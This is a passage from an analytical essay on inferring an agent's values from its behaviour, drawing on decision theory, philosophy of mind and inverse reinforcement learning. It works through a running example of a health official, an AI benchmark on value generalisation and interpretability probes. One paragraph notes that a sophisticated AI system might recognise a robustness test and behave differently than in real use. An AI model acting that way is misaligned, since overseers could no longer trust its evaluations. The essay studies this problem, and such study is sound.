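The repair works only if the observer has separate evidence of the norm. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of forbidden options that leaves at least one option permitted on each menu, so an observer could forbid everything except what the agent took, and any behaviour would pass. The observer could get the same result by redescribing the options, say as "an apple" and "the last apple". With fine enough descriptions, no option occurs twice, so no two choices can conflict. The guest's norm is credible because he would also leave the last biscuit, other guests behave the same way, and he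 can state the rule.

### Separating belief from value

The invitation to tea shows how a change of belief can look like a change of preference. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, made this a general criticism of revealed preference in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't reveal that he prefers death to life with her, although that life was open to him. Hausman also pointed to game theory, where players choose strategies but care about outcomes. The outcome of a strategy depends on what the other players do, so an observer can't infer a player's preferences from her strategy without knowing what she expected the others to do.

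A defender of revealed preference could point out that Romeo's choice reveals his preference between the options as he saw them. But an observer must already know what Romeo believed to describe the options that way.

Differences in beliefs can also exactly offset differences in values. Let *q* be the official's estimate of the probability that sending a file will protect anyone. She now compares *qah*, rather than *ah*, with *bp*. If she gives health and privacy equal weight and puts the probability at 0.8 for every file, she will make the same decisions as an official who gives health twice the weight of privacy and puts the probability at 0.4. An observer can learn only the product of the probability and the relative weight of health, however many of these files he sees.

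Frank Ramsey described a way to separate them in *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. Find an event that the agent doesn't care about in itself and considers as likely as not. If she prefers outcome A to outcome B, but doesn't mind whether she gets A when the event happens and B when it doesn't, or the reverse, the event qualifies.
2. Use bets on this event to measure her values. If A counts as 10 and B as 0, an outcome that she finds exactly as good as an even chance of A or B counts as 5. Further bets of this kind fill in the scale.
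3. Use the values to measure her other beliefs. Suppose she is indifferent between an outcome worth 6 and a bet that gives her A if sending the file would protect someone and B if it wouldn't. Her probability that it would protect someone is then 0.6.

Each step assumes that she chooses whatever has the highest expected value. If she dislikes gambling, she may settle for a certain outcome that is worth less to her than the bet, and the observer will assign that outcome the wrong value. So the method separates her beliefs from her values by assuming that she combines them without mistakes.

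Donald Davidson considered a harder case in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), where the interpreter doesn't understand the agent's language either. A stranger who utters a certain sentence whenever it rains may mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that it is dry and be wrong every time. Davidson's answer was a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the stranger is mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards, and uses that assumption to work out what the words mean.

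In a 1974 paper, David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a person could determine that person's beliefs and desires. He required an interpretation to make the person's conduct rational and to attribute beliefs and desires that make sense for someone with that person's history. He needed the second requirement because different sets of beliefs and desires can make the same conduct rational. For example, an official who withholds a file may want to protect the patient, or she may want to harm the patient and believe, absurdly, that secrecy harms people. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis acknowledged that fit with conduct alone would leave interpretation radically indeterminate.

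Daniel Dennett relied more on prediction. Someone who adopts what he called the *intentional stance* works out which beliefs and desires an agent ought to have, given its situation and purposes, and predicts that it will act rationally given them. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour. The strategy must also predict more than we could without it. A lectern fails this requirement because we can predict from its weight that it will stay where it is, without supposing that it wants to. The same requirement rules out Samuelson's apple. Dennett accepted that if two interpretations of an agent predict equally well, there may be no further fact about which is right.

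### One record of behaviour, many sets of values

Ramsey, Davidson, Lewis and Dennett all assume that the agent is largely rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a computer infers a person's goals from their behaviour.

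Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. The *reward function* gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, and represents what the agent wants. The *planner* turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill, bias and error. Together they produce a *policy*, which specifies what the agent would do in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible by supposing that he knows the whole policy. He only has to divide it into a planner and a reward function.

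An observer can't identify an agent's reward function from its policy alone, because any reward function fits any policy when paired with a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. Some of the resulting pairs are strange. For example, if an official sends files during epidemics and withholds them at other times, his policy fits a reward function that favors the opposite, paired with a planner that ignores it.

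| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Health and privacy, with priorities that depend on the circumstances | Fairly well, with some mistakes |
| The exact opposite | By working against her own wishes as effectively as the official above pursues hers |
| Nothing | By following a fixed routine |
| To do whatever she in fact does in each situation | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing whatever she in fact does in each situation | By always picking the action she likes least |

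All five descriptions match the official's behaviour in every situation, including the school with measles. Even if an agent is perfectly rational, some ambiguity about its rewards remains, though observing more situations can reduce the part that matters. More observations can't help here because the policy already covers every situation. Testing whether a description predicts new choices excludes rules that merely repeat the official's record, but it can't separate these five descriptions either.

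The reward functions that fit her behaviour do differ on what would help her. Suppose a software assistant takes over her filing and tries to give her what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure its failure by *regret*, which is how far the result falls short of the best possible. They apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half the worst possible regret. Since every reward function fits her behaviour, the assistant can't rule that one out.

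Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and argue in four steps:

1. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, because one only has to apply the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
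2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into the routine official, or into the official who wants to do whatever she does. These strange pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of a sensible pair takes little more than two minus signs. The official who wants the opposite is therefore about as simple as the sensible one.
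4. A sensible pair is probably more complex than the strange ones, because it must specify her mistakes. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair must record how strong this effect is, for which goods and in which people.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer the fourth step as a conjecture, and their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair takes a single character. They reply that any reasonable language can express operations such as negation briefly. The third step relies only on that claim, so even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to distinguish wanting something from wanting its opposite.

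### How far shared assumptions help

People nevertheless attribute wants and mistakes to each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which reward functions are more likely and what counts as approximately rational.

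A few such assumptions rule out every description in the table except the first. If people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the two officials who work against their own wishes. If what people want affects what they do, we can also rule out the official with the fixed routine. And if people want things such as health, privacy or an early evening, rather than to perform a long list of particular acts, we can rule out the official who wants to do whatever she does.

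However, a generally reasonable assumption can still give the wrong answer. Much work in inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often but make random mistakes. The probability of choosing an option is then proportional to the exponential of its value. Suppose the department's form sends the patient's name unless the official unticks a box. The anonymised file would do just as well, but she leaves the box ticked for 90 files out of 100. The odds are nine to one, so under this assumption sending the name is worth about 2.2 units (the natural logarithm of nine) more to her than leaving it out. If she is just overlooking the box, that inference is wrong, and a thousand more files would only make the observer more confident in it.

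It would help to change the form so that the box starts out unticked. If she still leaves it alone, the form's initial setting seems to determine what she does. Her choices would also fit a value of leaving forms as she finds them, but almost everyone would find carelessness more plausible, so here the shared assumption lets us choose between the two explanations.

Shared assumptions are less useful when both explanations are ordinary. Suppose the official refuses more requests late on Fridays. One observer thinks that she cares about health but makes worse decisions when she is tired. Another thinks that her decisions are sound and she would rather go home. Both accounts give her normal desires and normal competence. Whether her Friday refusals express her values depends on whether they were mistakes, and people disagree about whether a choice is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite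 a study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

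The official cannot settle the matter by saying which refusals she regrets, because her answers are also behaviour, and an official who always worked against her own wishes would presumably misreport them too. Shared assumptions rule out that possibility, but she could still have misjudged herself. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values vary with things as trivial as the order of the questions. People may also form some of those values only when someone asks about them.

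In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues used simulations to test whether the planner could be learned from data instead of assumed. Learning how an agent plans could give better estimates of its rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But to make this learning possible, they had to replace an exact planner with an approximate one, which lost more accuracy than the learning gained. They recommended combining data with what psychologists know about human biases. This supports Armstrong and Mindermann's reply, but it also means the inference can be no better than the account of human error it starts with.

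### Acting from a principle

An agent's values can also stay hidden when it makes no mistakes. Immanuel Kant's example, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else. He may do it because it is fair, or because a reputation for honesty brings in customers. In the first case he acts *from* a principle of honesty, and in the second he merely acts *in accordance with* it. Kant thought nobody could be certain which kind of motive lay behind an action, even their own.

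Rawls's sense of justice, one of the two moral powers he ascribes to citizens, requires them to act from the principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider whether an AI system without consciousness could meet this requirement. The requirement seems to call for an inner motive of the right kind, and such a system may have nothing to examine except its behaviour.

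They propose asking how robust an agent's compliance is instead of searching for an inner motive. As they read Rawls, he is concerned about citizens who comply while it suits them and defect when the balance of power shifts. These citizens are unsuitable because their compliance is fragile, however it feels to them. On this reading, an agent acts from a principle if it would keep to it in the full range of political circumstances it might face, including those in which breaking it would benefit the agent. An experimenter could put an AI system in the majority in some democratic process and then in the minority, and see whether it applies the same principles in both positions. Experimenters can run many more such trials on software than on people.

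An observer could test the official in a similar way, by seeing whether she protects privacy when nobody audits her work, when the patient is unpopular, and when a minister wants the file. If she stops protecting it as soon as the audits end, she was probably protecting herself. These tests clearly reveal more than watching her in a single setting, and they rely only on what she can be seen to do.

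But even a robust disposition may not come from the value it suggests. A shopkeeper who is convinced that honesty always pays will be honest with children and strangers, and he will charge a fair price even when he can't see how it will benefit him. This may not matter for Rawls's purposes, because other citizens can rely on him. It matters to someone who wants to know his values, because he values honesty only as a means to profit. To distinguish him from a shopkeeper who values honesty for itself, an experimenter would have to change his conviction that honesty pays, which may be too firm to change.

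A sincere motive can also give way under pressure. An official who cares about privacy may hand over a file when her manager threatens to dismiss her. We should not infer that she never valued privacy, because she may value her job more. An agent's persistence under pressure is therefore better evidence of how much weight she gives a value than of whether she holds it at all.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's proposal also allows a system to achieve robustness in different ways. One mechanism they mention monitors an agent and intercepts any action that breaks the rules. An official whose email program blocked every named file would protect privacy very reliably, but few people would credit her with acting from a principle. Perhaps the official and the program together act from one. An observer would then have to decide what counts as part of the agent before asking what it values.

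The hardest problem is that a robustness test must vary the circumstances as the agent sees them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a sophisticated system might recognise a test and behave differently than it would in real use. They set this aside because they claim only that such tests are possible in principle. It is a serious problem in practice, because an agent that complies strategically has the most reason to behave well when it suspects a test. A dishonest shopkeeper who takes every customer for an inspector will treat them all fairly. An experimenter can vary the customers, but unless he also varies what the shopkeeper believes about them, he is repeating the same trial. The experimenter therefore has to know the agent's beliefs to interpret a robustness test, which is the problem Hausman raised about choices in general.

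### Looking inside the system

Researchers can examine an AI system's internal computations as well as its behaviour. One common tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some feature of a text from the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes the text. To look for a representation of truth, a researcher might give a language model sentences labelled "true" or "false", such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", and train a probe to predict the labels using only the numbers from one layer of the network. If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, she may infer that the network represents whether a sentence is true. A probe for privacy or health could work in the same way.

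Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that this kind of evidence can't identify a belief or a desire without evidence from behaviour. One of their concerns is that researchers choose the labels. In experiments on models trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, probes gave very different results when researchers labelled the squares "black" and "white" than when they labelled them "mine" and "yours". A probe for truth might actually detect what experts generally believe, because most sentences would get the same label either way. In one early case, a probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, so it hadn't found a general representation of truth. Friedman and Duede report that later studies overcame many of these problems.

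Their main argument would hold even with better probes. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and *accepting* it, which means treating it as a sufficient basis for action. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says, fits with her other statements and persists from one hearing to the next, so an internal state that looks like a belief by these criteria could be an acceptance. Philosophers separate the two by changing the circumstances, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same when the practical stakes change, whereas acceptances vary with the stakes. To tell which one an agent has, an observer needs to see how it acts when the evidence changes and when the stakes do.

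The same argument applies to values. Suppose a probe shows that a system represents privacy as important whenever it handles medical records. The system may give weight to privacy in general, or only when acting as a medical assistant. To find out which, someone has to test it in other roles.

Internal evidence is still useful, and Friedman and Duede propose combining it with demanding tests of behaviour in many contexts. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are more hopeful, suggesting that internal evidence might eventually give a better account of why an AI system acts than people can give of each other's motives. They cite experiments in which researchers altered the numbers inside a model to find which premises its conclusion depended on, and findings that the reasoning a model writes out is not always what produces its action.

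Interventions of this kind can let researchers run tests that outside circumstances would not provide. If researchers could remove the shopkeeper's conviction that honesty pays and leave everything else in place, they could see whether he started to cheat. Friedman and Duede would still have a point, because the result would be behaviour, and researchers would need more behaviour to confirm that they had removed only that conviction, but they could not run the test at all without access to the inside.

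Internal evidence could also eliminate some of Armstrong and Mindermann's strange pairs. If the machinery behind an agent's decisions compares estimates of how many people will fall ill and how much privacy the patient will lose, the agent isn't following a fixed routine. The reversed pair is harder to eliminate. Suppose the machinery computes a number that rises with people's health and selects the action with the highest number. An observer could describe this machinery as competently maximizing a reward or perversely maximizing a penalty. The first description is better because, as Watson observed, valuing something partly consists in being disposed to try to get it. But that is a fact about what people mean by "valuing", which the observer couldn't learn by examining the machinery.

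## What one context shows and what further contexts add

An observer who assumes that the official is reasonably competent and wants ordinary things can begin to measure her priorities. Suppose he can put numbers on the health each disclosure would protect and the privacy it would sacrifice. If she adds up weighted gains and losses, she discloses a record when *a*/*b*, her weight on health divided by her weight on privacy, is greater than the privacy loss divided by the health gain. Each decision therefore sets a limit on *a*/*b*.

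| Circumstances | Gain for health | Loss of privacy | Decision | Ratio of health to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 10 | 4 | Discloses | Above 0.4 |
| Epidemic | 3 | 6 | Refuses | Below 2 |
| Epidemic | 5 | 5 | Discloses | Above 1 |
| Ordinary times | 5 | 5 | Refuses | Below 1 |

The three decisions in the epidemic fit any ratio between 1 and 2. Another record can narrow this range only if its loss divided by its gain falls between 1 and 2. If she sent a record with a gain of 10 and a loss of 1, that would show only that her ratio is above 0.1, which the observer already knew. Either decision on a record with a gain of 4 and a loss of 6 would cut the range in half.

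Her refusal in ordinary times doesn't fit, because no single ratio is both above 1 and below 1. At least one of the observer's assumptions is therefore false. Her ordering may depend on the context, with a ratio between 1 and 2 in epidemics and below 1 otherwise. She may have the same ratio throughout but disagree with him about the stakes. If she thinks sending the record in ordinary times would gain only 3, because nobody at the clinic has time to trace the patient's contacts, a fixed ratio between 1 and 1.67 fits all four decisions. Or she may have meant to send the record and pressed the wrong button.

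To check for a slip, the observer can give her similar records in ordinary times. If she presses the wrong button once in twenty decisions, at random, the chance of her doing it three more times in a row is 1 in 8,000. Repetition won't expose a mistake she makes every time, such as misreading a box on the form, so he should change the form as well.

Similar records can't tell him whether her beliefs or her priorities changed, because he can learn only the product of the gain she expects and her ratio. He needs a choice that doesn't involve privacy. Suppose that in ordinary times she has one free afternoon and can either prepare an anonymised version of the record for the clinic or run a vaccination session. He can vary the size of the session to find where she switches. If she switches when the session is worth 3, her beliefs explain her refusal. If she switches at 5, she agrees with him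 about the stakes, and a conditional ordering is the only one of the three explanations left.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

The official's records arrive one at a time, and what she does with one doesn't affect the next. A mouse in a maze may turn left because of something several turns ahead, so an observer has to work out which place on its route it wants to reach. Inverse reinforcement learning deals with choices like the mouse's. In a survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2018) present it as a way to avoid writing the agent's reward function by hand.

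The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, such as the squares of the maze, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each other state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Researchers call everything in this list except the reward function the *environment*. A reward received after *n* steps is multiplied by γ to the power *n*. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a good policy given the rewards, and the inverse problem is to infer the rewards from the policy.

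*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square, x. The agent would behave this way if only x were rewarding, but also if another square, y, offered a smaller reward and the agent passed through y whenever this didn't lengthen the journey. A differently arranged maze shows that y is rewarding. In a third maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven. This choice, like the official's decisions, sets a limit on a ratio. If the discount factor is 0.8 and there is nothing else of interest on the way, y must be worth more than 0.8 to the seventh power, or about a fifth, of what x is worth.

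Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In every state, the observed action must do at least as well as each alternative, assuming that the agent then continues as observed. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the rewards, and a reward function fits the policy if it satisfies them all, as a great many usually do. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every policy then earns the same total reward and is therefore optimal.

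Armstrong and Mindermann's officials had to decide in strange ways, but even a perfectly rational agent's choices can fit more than one set of values. The calculation with the official's ratio avoided this ambiguity only by assuming that both her weights were positive. If both were zero, she would have had no reason to prefer any option and could have made all four decisions on a whim. Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the largest margin. This gives the observer a definite answer, but he gets it from a preference among explanations and not from anything the agent did.

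Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described another family of rewards that lead to the same optimal behaviour. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward *R* with

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *s* is the state the agent leaves, *a* is its action and *s*′ is the state it enters. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to its reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole run these changes cancel, except for an amount that depends only on the starting state, so they can't change how policies rank.

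Suppose the official works with a daily discount factor of 0.9, and an analyst gives the state "file under review" a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of zero. Opening a review then adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her reward. Closing the file the next day subtracts 10, which is worth 9 when discounted to the day she opened it. If she keeps the file open indefinitely, she instead loses 1 each day, and those losses, discounted the same way, also total 9. An official who loves opening reviews and hates closing them therefore behaves exactly like one who doesn't care about either. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other change, except multiplying every reward by a positive number, is certain to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the decision problem.

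### What varied environments identify

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most earlier work inferred rewards from a single environment and aimed to imitate the agent there. Predicting what the agent will do elsewhere requires knowing more about its rewards. Potential shaping appears to limit how much an observer can learn about them by watching the agent in several environments. As Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) point out in *Calculus on MDPs*, it preserves the optimal policies whatever the probabilities of moving between states. An observer could therefore watch the agent in many different mazes without finding out whether its rewards include a shaping term.

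Researchers get around this by restricting what the reward can depend on. Amin and Singh let it depend on a single state. A shaping term depends on two states, the one the agent leaves and the one it enters, unless the potential is the same everywhere, in which case it only adds a constant. They also assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment and that the observer sees its whole policy. In their first result, the observer can give the agent's actions any consequences he likes, and he proceeds as follows:

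1. He pairs off the states and lets the agent either stay in one state of each pair or move to the other. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. He finds the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, he lets the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst.
3. He adjusts the odds of each gamble until he is close to the point at which the agent would switch. The probability of the best state at that point is the state's reward, on a scale where the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1.

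The second and third steps resemble Ramsey's method of measuring value with bets, applied to every state at once. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will tolerate, so doubling the number of states requires only a few more experiments. The observer can't discover the rewards' units or zero point, but Amin and Singh argue that these are only matters of representation, like counting money in dollars or cents. The result doesn't cover an agent that is indifferent between all states, since such an agent could happen to choose as if it had preferences.

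Few observers have this much control. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only choose from a limited set of environments, and they propose picking the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. In their simulations, the experimenter could change a maze of 100 squares only by building walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and selection rule they tried gave an estimate for some square's reward that was off by more than 5.

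Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that gets a bonus for varying its actions, so it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. Its reward can depend on the action as well as the state. The observer knows the agent's policy, the size of the bonus and everything about the environment except the reward.

With one environment, an observer can choose any *value function*, which gives the total that the agent can expect from each state onward, and exactly one reward function will then produce the observed policy. With ten states and three actions, there are 30 rewards to find. The policy gives only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the three actions in each state must add up to one. Ten numbers remain free, one for each state. The observer therefore can't tell how far the agent takes an action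 for its immediate reward and how far for the states it leads to.

A second environment can settle this if it has a different discount factor or different transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents with the same reward function act in two sufficiently different environments, either no reward function fits both policies or the observer can identify the reward function up to a constant. The observer can also recover the scale, because how often the agent chooses an action shows how much better that action is than the alternatives.

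Because the reward can't depend on which state comes next, a shaping term has to be averaged over the possible next states, and this average changes with the environment. The false rewards that fit the first environment are therefore mostly different from those that fit the second. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the environments are not "sufficiently different", and identification fails, if one shaping term in the first and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same false one. Cao and colleagues warn that if the environments are barely different enough, small errors in estimating the agent's policies can produce large errors in the inferred rewards.

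In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues let the reward depend on an action's outcome, which creates another ambiguity. Suppose sending a record has an even chance of stopping an outbreak and otherwise achieves nothing. An official who gets a reward of 4 if the outbreak stops and 0 if it doesn't expects a reward of 2 from sending the record. An official who gets −8 if it stops and 12 if it doesn't also expects 2, so the two will behave identically. If the chance rises to 90 per cent, the first expects 3.6 from sending the record and the second expects −6.

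Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Whatever expected rewards an observer assigns to the actions whose consequences have different probabilities in the new environment, some reward function produces them and also fits everything the agent did in the old environment. Most people would reject the idea that an official enjoys failing to stop outbreaks, but they would be relying on what they already believe about people. Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each contains information the other lacks, and they suggest using several environments for this purpose. Their results assume unlimited data and an agent that behaves as the observer's model says, which they acknowledge people seldom do.

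### When the reward changes with the context

All of these results assume that the agent's rewards stay the same when the environment changes. Amin and Singh use one unknown list of rewards for all their experiments. Cao and colleagues' theorem requires two agents with the same reward function. Skalse and colleagues ask what happens when someone learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another, assuming the true reward is the same in both. The assumption is reasonable for a mouse whose maze has new walls, because the walls change how far away the cheese is but probably not how much the mouse wants it. It fails for the official if her ordering is conditional, because an epidemic then changes how much she cares about health relative to privacy, as well as what disclosing a record would achieve.

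If her rewards could be completely different in every context, watching her in one would give no information about another. The observer would have a range of 1 to 2 for her ratio in epidemics and a limit of 1 for ordinary times, but he couldn't predict anything about the measles outbreak in the school.

Cao and colleagues' theorem does provide a warning when the assumption is false, since it allows for cases where no reward function fits both policies. The official's four decisions are a simple case. The warning is clearer when the agent has more actions. With ten states and two actions, the two policies supply 20 independent numbers. The observer needs 19 of them to fix the rewards up to a constant, which leaves one to check whether a single reward function fits. With three actions, he has 40 numbers and needs 29, which leaves 11. An official who can only send or withhold therefore gives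 him little to test the assumption with. If the check fails, he still has to find out whether the rewards changed, the agent misjudged what its actions would lead to, or it made mistakes of a kind the model doesn't include.

The simplest fix is to treat the context as part of the state. "Disclosing in an epidemic" and "disclosing in ordinary times" can then have different rewards within one reward function, which by definition stays the same across contexts. The observer then has to vary the environment while keeping the context fixed, for example by seeing several kinds of record during the epidemic and several outside it. If the two contexts have nothing in common, he has to solve the original problem separately for each.

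He would also get two separate scales. Suppose he finds a ratio of 1.6 in epidemics and 0.8 in ordinary times. She may care twice as much about health in an epidemic, or half as much about privacy. To tell which, he needs something that matters equally to her in both contexts, such as an hour of her own time. If she would give up two hours for a certain gain in health in ordinary times and four hours for the same gain in an epidemic, health matters more to her in an epidemic. But he has to assume that she values her free time equally in both, which is doubtful if the epidemic has taken up all her weekends.

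To predict her ratio in a new context from her choices in familiar ones, he needs a rule that connects the contexts. Suppose five yes-or-no conditions could affect her ratio, such as whether there is an epidemic and whether the patient is a child. They produce 32 possible contexts, each of which could have its own ratio. If each condition multiplies the ratio by a fixed factor, regardless of the others, he needs only a starting ratio and five factors. He can work out these six numbers from six well-chosen contexts and predict the ratios in the other 26.

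The rule is useful because its predictions can fail. If her ratio is 0.8 in ordinary times, doubles in an epidemic, and halves when the patient is a child, then it should be 0.8 again for a child's record in an epidemic. She should therefore refuse to send such a record when the gain and the loss are both 5. If she sends it, the conditions interact, as one would expect from Dancy's account of reasons. Perhaps she protects children's records more carefully only when there is time to ask their parents. The observer can add this interaction to his rule, but he then has another number to estimate and fewer contexts left for testing the rule.

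A rule can also depend on a quantity. If her ratio rises linearly from 0.8 when nothing is spreading to 1.6 at the epidemic's rate, a measles outbreak that spreads half as fast should give a ratio of 1.2, and she would disclose a record whose gain and loss are both 5. If the ratio changes only when the government declares an emergency, it is still 0.8 in the school, and she would refuse to disclose the record.

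Some researchers have relaxed the assumption of a single reward. Arora and Doshi list multiple reward functions among extensions of the traditional methods. But a collection of reward functions would be enough only for contexts the observer has already seen. In the school, he would also need to know which function applies.

### When a surface feature accompanies the value

The observer must also find out which feature of the context affects the agent's decisions. If every request during the epidemic came on a red form, "health first in epidemics" and "health first on red forms" fit her decisions equally well. More requests of the same kind wouldn't help the observer decide between them, but a single request on a red form in ordinary times might.

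*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in a test for language models. The models are the observers, and they predict what an imaginary user will choose. The test uses six of Ross's prima facie duties and the five of Schwartz's ten values that concern other people. It pairs these values with surface features of an AI assistant, such as whether it addresses the user formally or informally. People who rated the candidate features had judged the ones used to be shallow matters of taste, with neither alternative clearly better.

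In the examples given to the model, the value and the surface feature always occur together. For instance, the user might always choose a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that promotes justice. The test question then swaps the styles, so the choice is between an informal assistant that avoids harm and a formal one that promotes justice. A model that generalizes by value will predict that the user chooses the first, and one that generalizes by style will predict the second.

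Ashkinaze and colleagues used 400 such combinations across eight fields, including healthcare, law and education. They gave each model five, 20 or 40 examples followed by one test question, with ten different questions for each combination and number of examples, or 12,000 questions per model. The nine models together followed the value in 30% of their answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. In follow-up experiments, the researchers had the models reason step by step, or told them explicitly to generalise from the user's underlying value.

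| Model | Basic prompt | Reasoning step by step | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

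Every model followed the surface feature more often than the value. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall, though the larger model did better in two of the five pairs from the same family. The number of examples made almost no difference, as one would expect, because the fortieth example fit both explanations just as well as the first one did.

For the same reason, a low score doesn't show that a model reasoned badly. Nothing in the examples favours the value over the style, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the choice that matches the value isn't always reasonable. A score of 0.30 mostly shows which explanation the models default to when the examples fit both. The results with explicit instructions are stronger evidence of poor reasoning, because those instructions made clear what to look for and the combined score still reached only 0.33. The models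 accurately identified the options when the researchers told them which values the options embodied, so they seem to have had trouble inferring the value behind a series of choices.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also checked the material with people. When participants knew which value a user preferred, they expected the user to choose the matching option in 91 per cent of 200 trials. They didn't have to infer the value from ambiguous examples, so the checks don't show that people would beat the models on the test itself. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may favour different explanations.

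The scores were highest for tradition (0.51) and universalism (0.42), and lowest for fidelity and self-improvement. A model that inferred a user's priorities from confounded choices would therefore detect some values more easily than others, whatever the user cared about.

### What one context can establish

The benchmark's examples are uninformative because they all pair the value with the same style, and drawing them from forty different contexts would not fix this. Choices from a single context can show a good deal if they vary in the right ways.

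In the epidemic, three decisions placed the official's ratio between 1 and 2. If the observer keeps choosing records whose loss divided by gain is at the midpoint of the remaining range, seven more decisions will narrow the range to a width of less than 0.01. He should also vary the patients, diseases, clinics and forms, so that none of them always accompanies the larger gain for health. If the ratio holds across all these records, he can predict her decision on a new one during the epidemic, and he has good evidence that she is weighing health against privacy rather than reacting to something else.

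With more than two values, he can also check whether her priorities are consistent. Suppose she also cares about fairness between patients. If she gives health 1.5 times the weight of privacy, and privacy twice the weight of fairness, she should give health three times the weight of fairness. He can test this with records of her choices between health and fairness. If the ratio is 3, a single set of weights explains choices that he didn't use to estimate it. If it is 1, a weighted sum is the wrong description of her priorities even within the epidemic.

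This gives him a local ordering. To apply it elsewhere, he has to add the premise that everything her ordering depends on is the same in the new context, or have a rule for how any difference affects the ordering. Her choices during the epidemic can't supply this premise, however many he collects, because he never saw what she did without an epidemic. He may have other grounds for it. She might be following a written policy that makes no exception for epidemics, or he might want to predict her behaviour only in the next epidemic, under the same law and in the same job.

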